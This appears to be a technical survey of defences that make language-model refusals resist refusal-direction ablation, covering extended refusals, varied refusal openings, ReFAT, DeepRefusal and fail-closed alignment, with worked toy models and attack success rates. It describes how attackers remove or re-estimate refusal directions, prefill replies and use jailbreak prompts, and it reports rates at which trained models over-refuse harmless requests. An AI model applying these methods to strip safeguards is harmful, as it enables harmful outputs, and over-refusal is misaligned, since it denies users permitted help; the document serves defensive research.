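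| Toy model | End of prompt | Overview | Explicit refusal | Estimate at end of prompt | Estimate at explicit refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated | (6, 0, 0) | (6, 0, 0) | (6, 0, 0) | answers | answers |
| Spread | (6, 0, 0) | (0, 6, 0) | (0, 0, 6) | refuses | refuses |
| Delayed | (0, 2, 0) | (0, 2, 0) | (6, 0, 0) | refuses | answers |

The repeated model has its refusal signal at every position, but always along the same direction, so a single ablation removes all of it. The spread model has causal redundancy because an attacker can delete any one of its three directions and the other two will still trigger a refusal. The delayed model has only one working refusal direction, but its signal appears after the end of the prompt, where the usual estimate is taken. The estimate instead reflects a weaker difference, perhaps one of topic, that is unrelated to refusal.

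Refusal rates stay high after ablation, so the repeated model does not describe extended refusal. This result does not distinguish the spread model from the delayed one, because both resist the standard attack. Measuring stable rank at the end of the prompt would not distinguish them either, because it would be 1 for all three models. Labunets computes training losses only on the first token of the reply and notes that later tokens may introduce further directions.

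There is some reason to take the delayed model seriously. An ordinary refusal and an ordinary answer usually start with different words, so the model must have prepared for one or the other by the end of the prompt. An extended refusal starts with an overview, which could equally be the start of a helpful answer. The model therefore has less need to signal a refusal at that point. (Overviews of different topics also start with different words, which may affect the geometry in its own right.)

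While developing a different defence, Muhamed, Diab and Smith (*Decoy Direction Optimization*, 2026) found that a model could satisfy a training objective for whole refusals by starting to comply and then switching to a refusal mid-sentence. They regarded this as a degenerate solution and added a term that favours refusal words over compliance words at the first token. Extended-refusal fine-tuning also delays the explicit refusal, but the model begins with a neutral overview instead of compliance.

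One argument against the delayed model is that the decision to refuse must be based on something. A model that recognises a harmful request while reading the prompt could pass that information to later positions. An attack that removes one direction at every position would disrupt this if the information lay along that direction. Extended refusals mostly survived, so they must rely at least partly on something else, which could be one other direction or several.

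The text itself could even carry the refusal signal. At each step the model processes what it has already written, and deleting a direction from its activations does not delete those words. After training on thousands of extended refusals, a model might learn that a certain kind of overview leads to a refusal, and continue the pattern. This would be a real obstacle to ablation, but it would not require the signal to occupy many directions. It would also depend on the model writing the overview, which attackers can prevent by prefilling, that is, supplying the opening words of the reply. Brugere and colleagues' survey of earlier evaluations lists ablation as the only attack that Abu Shairah and colleagues ran.

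### How far the results extend

Abu Shairah and colleagues warn that their method may not withstand every jailbreak, especially prompts that manipulate the context in sophisticated ways. Even for ablation, the tests are narrow. Brugere and colleagues point out that the attack still relies on the difference in means, and their survey lists no comparisons with rival defences and no repeated training runs for the method. Results can vary considerably between runs. When Brugere and colleagues trained seven defences three times each on Qwen2.5-7B, the standard error of most composite scores, which run from 0 to 1, was below 0.04, but for one defence it was 0.197.

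The three models are also small and old by the standards of late 2026. A larger model may have more ways to represent refusal, and a newer one may already give reasons when it declines. Either difference could change how much the longer format helps.

Stronger attacks could more directly test the claim that extended refusal spreads the refusal signal across many dimensions. Muhamed and colleagues simulate an attacker who estimates a direction, removes it, and then estimates another on the altered model, accumulating directions. If refusal had spread widely, this attacker should need many rounds to remove it. On Llama 3 8B, even the best of the trained defences they compared had a worst-case attack success rate of 58%. Their comparison does not show extended refusal, so its performance under this kind of attack remains unknown.

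Other recent work has not independently replicated the original extended-refusal result. *Abliteration Mitigation via Refusal Aliases* (Truong, 2026) cites extended refusal as a defence that requires fine-tuning, but compares its new method with four other defences. Brugere and colleagues include extended refusal in their survey, but not among the seven defences they test.

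## Varying how refusals begin

Extended refusals change a reply's length, order and wording all at once, so it is hard to tell which change makes ablation less effective. Labunets studies only the first token of the refusal and argues that repeated openings help concentrate the refusal signal. If every refusal in the training data starts with "I", training pushes the activations for all harmful prompts in nearly the same direction, which an attacker can remove. A developer might then spread the signal just by varying the openings, whereas Abu Shairah and colleagues spread each refusal over many token positions.

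### The push from one refusal token

At the end of a harmful prompt, the model has an activation $h$ at its last layer. Each token $k$ in the vocabulary has its own vector $w_k$, and the token's score is the dot product $w_k \cdot h$. The model turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{w_k \cdot h}}{\sum_j e^{w_j \cdot h}}$$

Suppose the refusal in the training data starts with token $r$. The usual training loss for that token is $-\log p_r$, which is small when the model already expects $r$. Substituting the formula for $p_r$ gives

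$$\ell = -w_r \cdot h + \log \sum_j e^{w_j \cdot h}$$

and differentiating with respect to $h$ gives

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial h} = -w_r + \sum_j p_j w_j = -w_r + Wp$$

Here $W$ is the matrix whose columns are the token vectors, and $p$ is the list of probabilities. Gradient descent moves against the gradient, so it pushes $h$ towards $w_r$ and away from $Wp$, the average of the token vectors weighted by $p$. The push is zero when the model gives $r$ a probability of 1, because $Wp$ then equals $w_r$.

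Two harmful prompts with little in common, such as one about forgery and one about poison, can produce almost identical pushes. If both refusals start with "I", $w_r$ is the same for both, and if the model would otherwise have started both answers with "Here", $Wp$ is about the same too. Changing the first token of one refusal to "Sorry" changes $w_r$ and turns that refusal's push partly towards a new direction.

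Training adjusts weights and moves activations only indirectly, so this gradient approximates what training does. To measure the real effect, Labunets takes one very small training step on a single example, records how far the activations move at each layer, and restores the old weights. This produces one gradient-induced update for each prompt.

### Counting openings

The variety of openings has an exact stable rank. Take a matrix with one row for each refusal and one column for each token in the vocabulary. Put a 1 in the column of the token that opens the refusal and 0 everywhere else. Two rows are identical if their refusals share a first token and perpendicular if they don't, so each distinct opening contributes one direction. The squared singular value for that direction is $c_k$, the number of refusals that start with token $k$. These counts add up to the number of refusals $N$, which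 gives Labunets's lemma:

$$\text{stable rank} = \frac{N}{\max_k c_k} = \frac{1}{\max_k f_k}$$

where $f_k = c_k/N$ is the share of refusals that start with $k$. Only the most common opening matters. For 80 refusals:

| First tokens | Distinct openings | Stable rank |
|---|---|---|
| All "I" | 1 | 1 |
| 60 "I", 20 "Sorry" | 2 | 1.33 |
| Four openings, 20 refusals each | 4 | 4 |
| 65 "I", 15 others used once each | 16 | 1.23 |

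The last dataset has 16 openings but a lower stable rank than the dataset with two openings. A developer who wants a higher stable rank has to make the most common opening less common. Rewording the refusals may not be enough, since "I'm sorry", "I can't" and "I must decline" all start with "I".

Publicly available safety datasets are repetitive. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions*, compared about 100,000 safety replies from each of three datasets with 100,000 general replies. They counted distinct pairs of neighbouring tokens as a share of all pairs. The share was 4.8% in WildJailbreak, 10.3% in the safety part of the Tülu 3 training mix and 15.2% in WildGuardMix, against 20.5% in the general replies. "I'm sorry" appeared 5,062 times in the Tülu safety replies, far more often than any common phrase in the general sample,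 but in only about one reply in 20. These counts cover whole replies, so they don't give the first-token shares used in the lemma.

### Why the gradients vary less than the openings

The gradients also contain $Wp$, which does not depend on the chosen opening and so limits how much the gradients vary. As a toy model, suppose all token vectors have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other, and the model initially starts every reply with "Here". A refusal that opens with token $k$ then pushes the activation along $w_k - w_{\text{Here}}$. With $m$ equally common openings, the stable rank of these pushes is $2m/(m+1)$, which is 1 for one opening, 1.6 for four and about 1.9 for 16. It never reaches 2 because all the pushes share the component $-w_{\text{Here}}$.

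Varied openings can still weaken ablation in this model. Suppose training has moved each harmful prompt's activation by exactly one push, and the attacker removes the direction of the average push. Every push extends equally far along that direction, so ablation subtracts the average push itself and leaves

$$(w_k - w_{\text{Here}}) - (\bar{w} - w_{\text{Here}}) = w_k - \bar{w}$$

where $\bar{w}$ is the average of the $m$ opening vectors. "Here" regains all of the score it had lost. With a single opening, $w_k = \bar{w}$ and the refusal token loses everything it had gained. With four openings, it keeps three quarters of its gain. The model refuses if that is enough to beat "Here", so more variety makes refusal more likely to survive but doesn't guarantee it.

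### From the last layer to the middle layers

The calculation so far applies to the last layer, but Labunets finds that ablating OLMo-2-1B reduces refusals most with directions from layers 7 to 10, in the middle of the model's 16 layers (numbered 0 to 15). The argument therefore holds only if gradients that are concentrated at the last layer are still concentrated at these middle layers.

During training, backpropagation computes each example's gradient at an earlier layer by multiplying its gradient at a later layer by the Jacobian, a matrix that describes how small changes at the earlier layer affect the later one. The Jacobian can stretch some directions more than others, and its condition number is the largest stretch divided by the smallest. Because stable rank depends on squared lengths, the multiplication can raise or lower it by a factor of at most the condition number squared. This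 limit is 4 for a condition number of 2, while a condition number of 1 means that all directions are stretched equally and the stable rank stays the same.

This theorem assumes that every prompt has the same Jacobian. In a real transformer the Jacobian depends on the prompt, partly because attention, which moves information between tokens, works differently on each text. Labunets calls the assumption idealised and tests how well a single shared matrix can reproduce the gradients of 80 examples. The 20 strongest directions at layer 15 hold 99.8% of the squared length of the gradients there, but the best shared matrix using those directions leaves an error 59% as large as the layer 7 gradients.

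The bound is also very loose. The fitted matrix has a condition number of about 15.4, so the theorem allows the stable rank to change by a factor of nearly 240, even though the stable rank of 80 examples cannot exceed 80. The direct measurements are much more useful, and they suggest that concentration at the last layer carries back to the middle of this network. With the prompts held fixed, the stable rank of the gradients was 1.9 to 2.5 times higher at layer 7 than at layer 15. For gradient-induced updates, measured on varying sets of prompts, the stable rank at layer 7 was 0.7 to 1.1 times that at layer 15.

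### When the direction appears

The Allen Institute for AI publishes versions of its OLMo model from successive stages of training. Labunets tested five of them on 60 harmful prompts. The base model, which has only learned to predict text, seldom refused, and ablation had almost no effect on it. The next version had undergone supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce example replies. It refused nearly all of the prompts, and ablation reduced its refusals. The refusal direction in this version closely matched the directions in the three later versions.

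This timing fits the idea that refusal training creates the direction, although the base model could represent refusal in some way that the difference in means does not detect. The later versions lost substantially more refusals to ablation than the supervised version did, even though their stable ranks were about the same, so something other than stable rank must explain the difference. Labunets points out that the stages vary in data, training objectives and number of updates, so the comparison can't identify the cause.

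### Comparing updates with refusal residuals

If refusal training produced the refusal signal, simulated training steps should move activations in the directions that the signal already occupies. Labunets compared the gradient-induced updates from such steps with refusal residuals on seven sets of harmful prompts. The training targets were the model's own refusals, its answers after ablation, and random English tokens.

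Steps towards refusals moved the average activation further along the refusal direction, and steps towards the other two targets moved it back. The gradient formula suggests why even random words had this effect. When the model already predicts "I" as the first token, $Wp$ is close to $w_{\text{I}}$, so training it to start with any other token pushes it away from "I". The refusal direction may therefore partly represent whether the reply will begin with the usual refusal word. This explanation is only partial, since the formula describes the last layer and the pattern was clearer at layer 7.

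The updates and residuals also had similar stable ranks for refusal targets, both around 1 to 3. This similarity alone is weak evidence, because two signals can be equally concentrated along unrelated directions. At layer 7, the strongest direction in the updates had an average cosine similarity of 0.56 with the refusal direction, ignoring sign, which is far above chance but well below the 1 of an exact match.

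Labunets also subtracted the averages and compared the directions of the remaining variation. At layer 15, the updates from refusals overlapped with the residuals more than the updates from either control did, on every dataset. At layer 7, the overlap was lower and depended more on the set of prompts than on the kind of target. So there is better evidence that refusal training explains the main direction than that it explains the smaller ones, at least at the layer where Labunets ran the attack.

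### Varying the openings without retraining

Labunets next varied the openings without changing the model's weights. The first of these experiments used 80 harmful prompts that the model refused with a reply starting with "I". Labunets paired each prompt with a short refusal drawn at random from a pool of 1 to 16 phrases, each with a different first token, and computed the gradients. More openings gave gradients with a higher stable rank. The increase soon levelled off at the last layer, as it does in the toy model, but was larger in the middle layers. Because the prompts stayed the same, differences in topic cannot explain the result. However, the result concerns only the direction of a possible training step and is not direct evidence about ablation.

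A second experiment did include ablation. Labunets chose nine sets of 80 prompts from WildJailbreak, all of which the model refused. The sets differed in how many different tokens the dataset's own replies began with, from 1 to 16. Sets with more opening tokens had refusal residuals with a higher stable rank from the middle layers onwards. Ablating the difference in means also affected these sets less, with a smaller increase in harmful replies and a slightly smaller drop in refusals.

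Here the prompts differ as well as the openings. People and models refuse different requests in different ways, so choosing prompts by the dataset's reply may also select for topic or style. A set that covers more topics could easily have more varied activations for that reason alone. This explanation is harder to dismiss because the model's own refusals to these prompts had far less varied openings than the dataset's replies, so the extra variety in its activations did not come simply from preparing to write different first words. It could reflect the prompts or be a trace of earlier training on similar data.

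### Fine-tuning on chemistry refusals

The most direct test keeps the prompts fixed and retrains the model. Labunets took 40 harmless chemistry questions, which OLMo normally answers, and paired them with refusals that had 1, 4, 8, 12 or 16 different first tokens, spread as evenly as possible. By the lemma, the openings had stable ranks of 1, 4, 8, 10 and 13.3. Labunets fine-tuned a separate copy of the model on each version and stopped at the first checkpoint that refused at least 60% of the questions. This kept the initial refusal rates similar, because a model that initially refused more would have more refusals to lose.

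At these checkpoints, models trained with more openings had refusal residuals with higher stable ranks, and ablation removed fewer of their refusals. The models had the same refusal rate but different amounts of training, because they took different numbers of steps to reach 60%. This difference could have affected the comparison, since the effect of ablation peaked within a narrow period of training and then declined.

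Labunets also tracked the models with 8 and 16 openings throughout training, so each can be compared at its most vulnerable. The largest drop in the refusal rate was 55 percentage points with 8 openings and 37.5 points with 16, or 22 and 15 of the 40 questions. The theory predicts a difference in this direction, but a gap of seven questions could change noticeably if someone repeated the training. The model with 16 openings was still far from safe. If it was refusing about 24 questions at that point in training, in line with the 60% threshold, ablation removed more than half of its refusals.

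### Would random openings work at scale?

Labunets assigned the chemistry openings at random, so nothing in a question indicates which opening belongs to it. A model trained on only 40 questions can memorise the pairs, which requires activations that differ between questions. This could explain some of the increase in stable rank.

Memorising is much harder with a large dataset. If 16 openings are equally common and unrelated to the prompts, the best general strategy is to give each one a probability of 1/16 whenever the model refuses. The model can produce those probabilities with the same activation for every harmful prompt. The targets would then have a stable rank of 16 while the refusal residuals had a stable rank of 1. The gradient formula leads to the same conclusion, because the push averaged over random openings is $\bar{w} - Wp$, which is identical for any two prompts with the same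 predictions.

Openings that depend on the request might avoid this problem. If refusals about weapons began differently from refusals about fraud, the model would have to distinguish the two to predict the first token, so it would probably represent them along somewhat different directions. But an attacker who cares only about weapons could estimate a direction from weapons prompts alone, since the refusals to those prompts would all begin the same way.

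Labunets estimated each refusal direction on the same prompts used to test the attack. This favours the attacker, which is sensible when testing a defence, but it doesn't show whether the protection would extend to requests outside the training data. A larger experiment with new test prompts could show how much of the effect comes from memorising.

### Effects on harmless requests

The available evidence suggests that varied refusals make a model decline fewer harmless requests. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 1,024 general examples and 256 safety examples, changing only how the safety replies were written. They then tested the model on two sets of harmful prompts and two sets of harmless prompts that sound dangerous, such as a question about where to shoot a good photo.

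| Safety replies in training | Harmful prompts answered | Harmless prompts answered |
|---|---|---|
| Stock refusal, then a reason | 2% and 2% | 39% and 41% |
| One of 15 refusal phrasings, then a reason | 2% and 2% | 55% and 55% |
| "Thank you for asking!", then a reason | 2% and 4% | 44% and 46% |
| Reason only | 2% and 6% | 71% and 60% |

Replacing the stock refusal with 15 different phrasings made the model more helpful without making it answer more harmful prompts. Starting every safety reply with "Thank you for asking!" made the model decline many more harmless prompts than giving the reason alone did, even though those words do not express a refusal. This supports the idea that a repeated opening can become a shortcut, whatever it means.

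Kim and Kim measured over-refusal and found that varied openings need not increase it. They did not test ablation, so their results don't show that varied openings protect against it. Their 15 phrasings also varied the style of the whole sentence, so they don't count as 15 different first tokens in Labunets's sense.

### Other training methods and stronger attacks

Labunets's derivation covers only supervised fine-tuning, while developers often add further stages that compare or score whole replies. In OLMo, these later stages mostly preserved the direction that supervised fine-tuning had produced, possibly because each stage started from the previous one. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) instead trained three base models of 8 or 9 billion parameters separately with each of three methods: supervised fine-tuning, supervised fine-tuning with written reasoning before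 the safety decision, and ORPO, which learns from pairs of preferred and rejected replies. In all three models, the refusal directions differed between methods. The directions from ordinary supervised fine-tuning and ORPO were more similar to each other than to the direction from training with reasoning.

Nguyen and colleagues conclude that both the training objective and the data shape refusal. Their comparison does not fully separate the two, because ORPO needed paired replies and used a different set of prompts. The models that learned to reason first also began their replies with that reasoning, so the new openings could partly explain the change in their refusal directions. That explanation would fit Labunets's account, but the experiment was not designed to test it.

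The evidence on openings and ablation comes from one family of small models, English text and a few dozen prompts at a time. Labunets considered only attacks that remove a single vector, and thinks varied refusals are unlikely to be a complete defence on their own. An attacker might defeat them by removing several directions, but Labunets notes that this works only if the directions generalise across prompts and the model still performs well without them. The chemistry experiment tested neither condition.

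## Training refusal to survive the removal of its own directions

Training on longer or more varied refusals can change a model's internal refusal signal only indirectly. A more direct method is to carry out the attack during training. The developer deletes the refusal direction from the activations and trains the weights until the model refuses anyway. Unlike ordinary training, this method rewards a backup refusal signal, because the loss stays high without one.

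A model that learns to keep refusing after its refusal directions are removed may have developed several signals that work separately, or it may have moved a single signal to a new direction, which an attacker can find by estimating the refusal direction again.

### Removing one direction during training

Yu, Do and colleagues (2025) introduced the first of these methods, ReFAT, in *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training*, as a defence against jailbreak prompts that takes little compute. They found that four kinds of jailbreak all shifted the activations of harmful prompts roughly opposite to the refusal direction. When they restored the component along that direction to its usual value, the jailbreaks mostly stopped working. Removing the direction could therefore replace the jailbreaks during training.

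Adversarial training normally searches for the perturbation $\delta$ that does most to make the model comply, and then trains the model to resist it:

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\left[\min_{\delta} z_\theta(H + \delta)\right]$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's weights, $H$ is its activations on a harmful prompt, and $z$ is higher when the model favours refusing over complying. ReFAT skips the inner search and always removes the refusal direction. Each update takes about 1.5 forward passes (running the model) and one backward pass (computing gradients), compared with 11 of each for two methods that search by gradient descent. To justify the shortcut, Yu and colleagues compared refusal directions with 99 random perturbations and found that the directions from the last few layers came close to the worst case. This is a weak test because a random direction among thousands of dimensions usually has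 little effect on refusal.

Write $P(y \mid x)$ for the probability that the model gives reply $y$ to prompt $x$, and $P^{-r}$ for the same probability with the refusal direction removed. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -p\,\mathbb{E}[\log P^{-r}(y \mid x)] - (1-p)\,\mathbb{E}[\log P(y \mid x)] - \mathbb{E}[\log P(y' \mid x')]$$

where $x$ is a harmful prompt with refusal $y$, and $x'$ is a harmless prompt with helpful answer $y'$. The model practises refusing with the direction removed a fraction $p$ of the time and intact the rest of the time, while the last term keeps it helpful. The refusal direction moves as the weights change, so ReFAT computes it again every four steps, separately for each layer, from 32 harmful and 32 harmless prompts.

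The table shows how often each model gave a harmful response when Yu and colleagues removed the direction. In this test they set the component along the direction to its average on harmless prompts, because setting it to zero had damaged the models' performance.

| Model | Original | Same data, no removal in training | ReFAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 53.3% | 50.8% | 10.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 85.6% | 70.0% | 21.1% |
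| Gemma 7B | 92.8% | 44.2% | 18.8% |

The middle column is the kind of control that the extended-refusal study lacked. Extra refusal examples helped a little on two models and a good deal on Gemma, but removing the direction during training brought a large further improvement on all three. The ReFAT version of Llama gave harmful responses to 7.6% of prompts without an attack, and removing the direction after training raised that rate by less than three percentage points.

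Under ablation, this model often opened in a friendly, compliant tone and then refused. One reply to a request for help with identity theft began with a joke about warnings before declining. So the refusal doesn't always depend on a signal that controls the first few words. The toy model with a delayed signal is similar in this respect. Most of the remaining failures that Yu and colleagues examined came from optimised prompts that pushed the model into another language or into slang, far from the English instructions used to compute the direction.

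ReFAT's reported results have been hard to reproduce. Coalson and Hong left it out of their comparison because it has no official implementation and they could not reliably match the published figures. Brugere and colleagues found that their retrained version gave little protection against direct weight edits on Qwen2.5-7B.

### Moving the signal to a new direction

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Surface Alignment*, also remove one direction, but they compute it once on the original model and keep it fixed. Their method, DeepRefusal, removes it at random places:

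$$h'_{l,t} = h_{l,t} - Q_l\,M_{l,t}\,(h_{l,t} \cdot r)\,r$$

Here $h_{l,t}$ is the activation at layer $l$ and token position $t$. The switch $Q_l$ selects layers and the switch $M_{l,t}$ selects positions within them. Each switch is 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise. With their preferred value of $p = 0.5$, an activation loses its component along $r$ a quarter of the time.

DeepRefusal also trains the model to recover after it has begun to comply. If $P'$ is the probability of a reply under random removal and $c$ is the first 20 to 25 tokens of a harmful answer, the loss is

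$$\mathcal{L} = -0.2\,\mathbb{E}[\log P'(y \mid x, c)] - 0.8\,\mathbb{E}[\log P'(y \mid x)]$$

The first term rewards switching to a refusal partway through a reply. The second applies to replies from their beginning. The training data include both refusals and helpful answers to benign prompts.

Xie and colleagues tested two versions of the ablation attack. One reuses the direction from the original model, and the other computes a new direction on the model under attack. The table gives the attack success rates.

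| Training | Llama 2 7B, old direction | Llama 2 7B, new direction | Llama 3 8B, old direction | Llama 3 8B, new direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.4% | 90.4% | 92.5% | 92.5% |
| Refusal examples | 20.7% | 73.3% | 70.8% | 83.5% |
| Refusal examples, some after a harmful opening | 16.3% | 80.6% | 76.6% | 77.7% |
| DeepRefusal | 0.0% | 36.9% | 0.4% | 0.2% |

On Llama 2, ordinary refusal training seems to prevent most of the attack's success if the attacker uses the direction estimated before training. Most of that protection disappears when the attacker re-estimates the direction on the trained model, so training apparently moved the refusal signal without making it much harder to remove. DeepRefusal does better, but more than a third of harmful prompts still get through on Llama 2 after re-estimation. On Llama 3, it withstood both directions and three other ways of constructing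 a direction, none of which succeeded on more than 1.3% of prompts.

The same gap between old and new directions appears when $p$ varies. At $p = 0.3$, the old direction worked on 11.1% of prompts for Llama 3 and a new one on 73.5%. At $p = 0.5$ the rates were 0.4% and 3.3% (0.2% in the main comparison), and at $p = 1$ they were 0.2% and zero. One possible reason is that when removal is rare, a later layer can write the signal along $r$ again after one layer removes it, so the model can refuse without learning a new direction. Frequent removal prevents this, but it also makes the model refuse more harmless prompts, from 23.5% at $p = 0.3$ to 28.5% at $p = 0.5$ and 49.5% at $p = 1$.

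Xie and colleagues chose a fixed direction because directions recomputed during training were unstable. When they tried recomputing them as ReFAT does, ablating a new direction bypassed the resulting Llama 3 model's refusals on 75.8% of prompts, whereas Yu and colleagues reported 10.4% for ReFAT on the same base model. The comparison is weak evidence about whether recomputing works, because something else seems to have gone wrong in that run. Prefilling the start of the reply also succeeded 76.2% of the time on that model, but almost never on the main DeepRefusal model.

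A model can also become more robust without spreading the signal. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (Abbas, Petrova and colleagues, 2025) studied a method that perturbs a model's activations during training without targeting the refusal direction. In Llama 2 7B, the activation differences between harmful and harmless prompts were more concentrated after this training than in the original model. The leading component accounted for more than 54% of the variance, and the first two together for about 74%. If those are shares of the squared singular values, the stable rank is below 1.9.

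### Removing every direction found so far

Coalson and Hong point out that a model trained without one direction can fall back on another it has already learned. Their method keeps a list of directions and removes all of them at once. They call it fail-closed alignment, in contrast to ordinary, fail-open models. The full procedure has ten rounds, each with a search, a removal and a period of training.

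The search looks for the direction that most strongly controls refusal in the current model. It starts from the difference in means, applies the gradient-based method of Wollschläger and colleagues, and adds the resulting direction to the list.

For the removal, let $Q$ be a matrix whose columns are perpendicular unit vectors that span every direction on the list. Each activation then becomes

$$h' = h - QQ^\top h$$

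The product $QQ^\top h$ is the part of the activation that lies in the span. Coalson and Hong call its removal multi-feature ablation and apply it at every layer and token position, but only on harmful prompts.

The model then trains to refuse regardless. Writing $P^{-Q}$ for probabilities under removal, and $P_0$ for those of the original model, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\mathbb{E}[\log P^{-Q}(y \mid x)] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{KL}(P_0 \,\|\, P)]$$

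The KL divergence in the second term penalises changes in benign behaviour. It measures how far the model's next-token probabilities on benign prompts have drifted from the original model's, and is zero when they match. The weight $\lambda$ is 1. Coalson and Hong used 5,000 harmful prompts and 4,700 benign ones, including 200 that only sounded dangerous. With one exception for Llama 2, the original model wrote all the replies, so that training wouldn't also teach the model another model's style.

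### Two rounds in a toy model

Suppose a model has three coordinates and refuses when any of them exceeds 3. Benign prompts give $(0, 0, 0)$, and every harmful prompt initially gives $(6, 0, 0)$.

In round 1, the search finds $r_1 = (1, 0, 0)$. Removing it from a harmful activation leaves $(0, 0, 0)$ and the model answers, so training changes the weights until the model refuses even with $r_1$ removed. One way is to add a second signal along the second coordinate. An intact harmful activation is now $(6, 6, 0)$, and removing $r_1$ leaves $(0, 6, 0)$, which is enough for a refusal.

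In round 2, the search starts from the updated model's difference in means, now $(6, 6, 0)$. Suppose it settles on that direction, $r_2 = (1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$. Because $r_1$ and $r_2$ are not perpendicular, removing one after the other doesn't remove everything in their span. Removing $r_1$ leaves $(0, 6, 0)$, and then removing $r_2$ leaves $(-3, 3, 0)$. The matrix $Q$ avoids this problem because its columns can be $(1, 0, 0)$ and $(0, 1, 0)$, which are perpendicular and span the same plane. Then $QQ^\top h = (6, 6, 0)$, and subtracting it leaves nothing. The model has to learn a third signal, and an intact harmful activation becomes $(6, 6, 6)$.

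This model still refuses when an attacker removes $r_1$ and $r_2$ together. But the difference in means is now $(6, 6, 6)$, and removing that one direction leaves $(0, 0, 0)$. The sum of the three signals is a single point of failure, as in case A of the first worked example. A third round would find this new direction and train the model to survive without it, but it could also add a fourth signal and create a new sum. Training tests the model only against directions the search found before the latest signal existed.

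Real models might avoid this problem if the signals vary from one harmful prompt to another, because no single direction would then match them all. The signals could also appear at different layers. If a layer reads the activation when only the first signal is present, removing the direction of the sum changes $(6, 0, 0)$ to $(4, -2, -2)$, and that layer can still detect the signal. The training loss doesn't require either arrangement, so only testing the finished model can show whether it has one.

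The toy model also assumes that old signals persist as new ones develop. The loss doesn't require this either, because training removes those signals on harmful prompts before computing the loss. A real model could lose an old signal as its weights change and end up with fewer working directions than are on the list.

### Results against jailbreak prompts

Most of the evaluation used jailbreak prompts without changing the activations. Coalson and Hong trained five models with 2 to 14 billion parameters and tested six jailbreaks, including optimised suffixes, handwritten templates, persuasive rewordings and requests with their words reversed. The attack success rate averaged 1.6% across the trained models and attacks. Compared with the original models, each model's rate fell by between 90.3% (from 47.5% to 4.6% on Gemma 2 9B) and 97.3% (from 40.9% to 1.1% on Gemma 2 2B).

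The trained models complied with 88.5% of benign prompts on average, compared with 70.5% to 77.8% for four other defences. This average gives equal weight to ordinary instructions and harmless requests that sound dangerous. Compliance averaged about 97% on the ordinary instructions and about 80% on the dangerous-sounding requests, with the latter ranging from 46% for Llama 2 7B to 96% for Qwen 2.5 14B. There were only 50 dangerous-sounding requests, so each one accounted for two percentage points of a model's score on that set.

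Latent adversarial training, the method that Abbas and colleagues studied, did almost as well as fail-closed alignment against the jailbreaks, which succeeded 2.1% of the time on average. The difference was not statistically significant. Fail-closed alignment had a clearer advantage in compliance, where latent adversarial training scored 77.6%. Fail-closed alignment also needed less compute, with about two forward and two backward passes per update instead of 11 of each. On Granite 4.1 8B, a newer model, jailbreaks succeeded slightly less often against DeepRefusal (0.7%) than against the fail-closed version (1.9%), but DeepRefusal complied with only 64.9% of benign prompts, compared with 99.8% for the fail-closed version.

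Coalson and Hong varied the method on Gemma 2 2B to find out which parts mattered, using the four jailbreaks that worked best on the original models:

- More rounds helped up to the seventh, by which point the attack success rate had fallen from 54.8% to 1.2%. Much of the gain came in the first four or five.
- Removing only the latest direction in each round, instead of the whole span, made jailbreaks five times as successful.
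- Replacing the gradient search with the difference in means kept the success rate low, at 0.9%, but reduced accuracy on general tests by 5.1%. These directions may overlap more with concepts that the model needs for other tasks.
- Without the KL penalty, the model complied with only 40.8% of benign prompts. Doubling the penalty raised compliance to 94.5%, with a small increase in successful attacks.

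Low-rank adaptation, which keeps the original weights fixed and trains small added matrices, also worked. It trained about 5% as many parameters as full training, and its success rates and accuracy were within about 0.6 points on Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B. Compliance with benign requests improved, from 86.1% to 94.4% on Gemma.

All these comparisons measured success against prompts. Coalson and Hong also saved a version of each model after every round and chose the final one by its resistance to jailbreaks, so some final models may have been trained for fewer than ten rounds. The results don't show whether the same number of rounds, or the same saved version, would be best against removal of the refusal directions.

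### Are the directions independent?

Coalson and Hong describe the learned directions as causally independent, meaning that each can produce refusals without the others. Their main evidence comes from ten directions in Llama 3 8B. Before testing each direction, they subtracted any part that lay in the span of earlier ones. This step matters because the search accepts a new direction even if it lies almost entirely within that span. For a direction of length 1, the part outside the span needs a length of only 0.00001.

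They added each direction separately while the model processed benign prompts. Five of the ten reduced compliance below 80%, and three of those reduced it below 10%. Several directions can therefore cause refusals, but the test left the other directions in place, so an added direction could have worked through another one in a later layer. Wollschläger and colleagues' stricter test of representational independence would help rule this out.

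Coalson and Hong removed the first direction, then the first two together, and so on. With all ten removed, the model gave harmful responses to only 1% of prompts. In the same test, the rate rose to 97% for a version trained by removing only the latest direction in each round. That version had also learned several directions that could cause refusal when added, so having several such directions does not guarantee that refusal will survive their removal.

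The comparison favours fail-closed alignment because the full procedure trains the model to refuse with all ten directions removed, and the other version was not trained under that condition. A low attack success rate on new prompts shows that the training generalised, but it doesn't show that each of the ten directions can sustain refusal by itself. If the model still refuses after losing all ten, something else must be responsible. To test whether the fourth direction, for example, could sustain refusal, a researcher would have to remove every other source of refusal and leave the fourth in place.

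The activations give further reason to doubt that the model has ten separate backups. The first five directions were two to three times more active on harmful prompts than on benign ones, while the last five had cosine similarities near zero with the model's activations. Coalson and Hong suggest that later rounds may have produced nonlinear mechanisms that their search can't capture, which would mean that the model's robustness in those rounds doesn't come from additional directions.

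Further tests on the finished models show that at least some of the directions persisted through training:

| Model | Directions that cut benign compliance below 80% | Below 10% | More active on harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 5 | 3 | 8 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 4 | 2 | 7 |

The last column counts differences that are statistically significant, however small, which is how it can include directions that were barely active in Llama.

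Jailbreaks weakened the five active directions in Llama unevenly. Two attacks reduced the first two directions by 53% to 58% and the next three by 25% to 45%. Another reduced all five by only 10% to 15%. Coalson and Hong conclude that some directions always remain active enough to enforce refusal. The measurements are consistent with this, but they don't show which remaining signals caused the model to refuse.

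### Removing a fresh direction from the finished model

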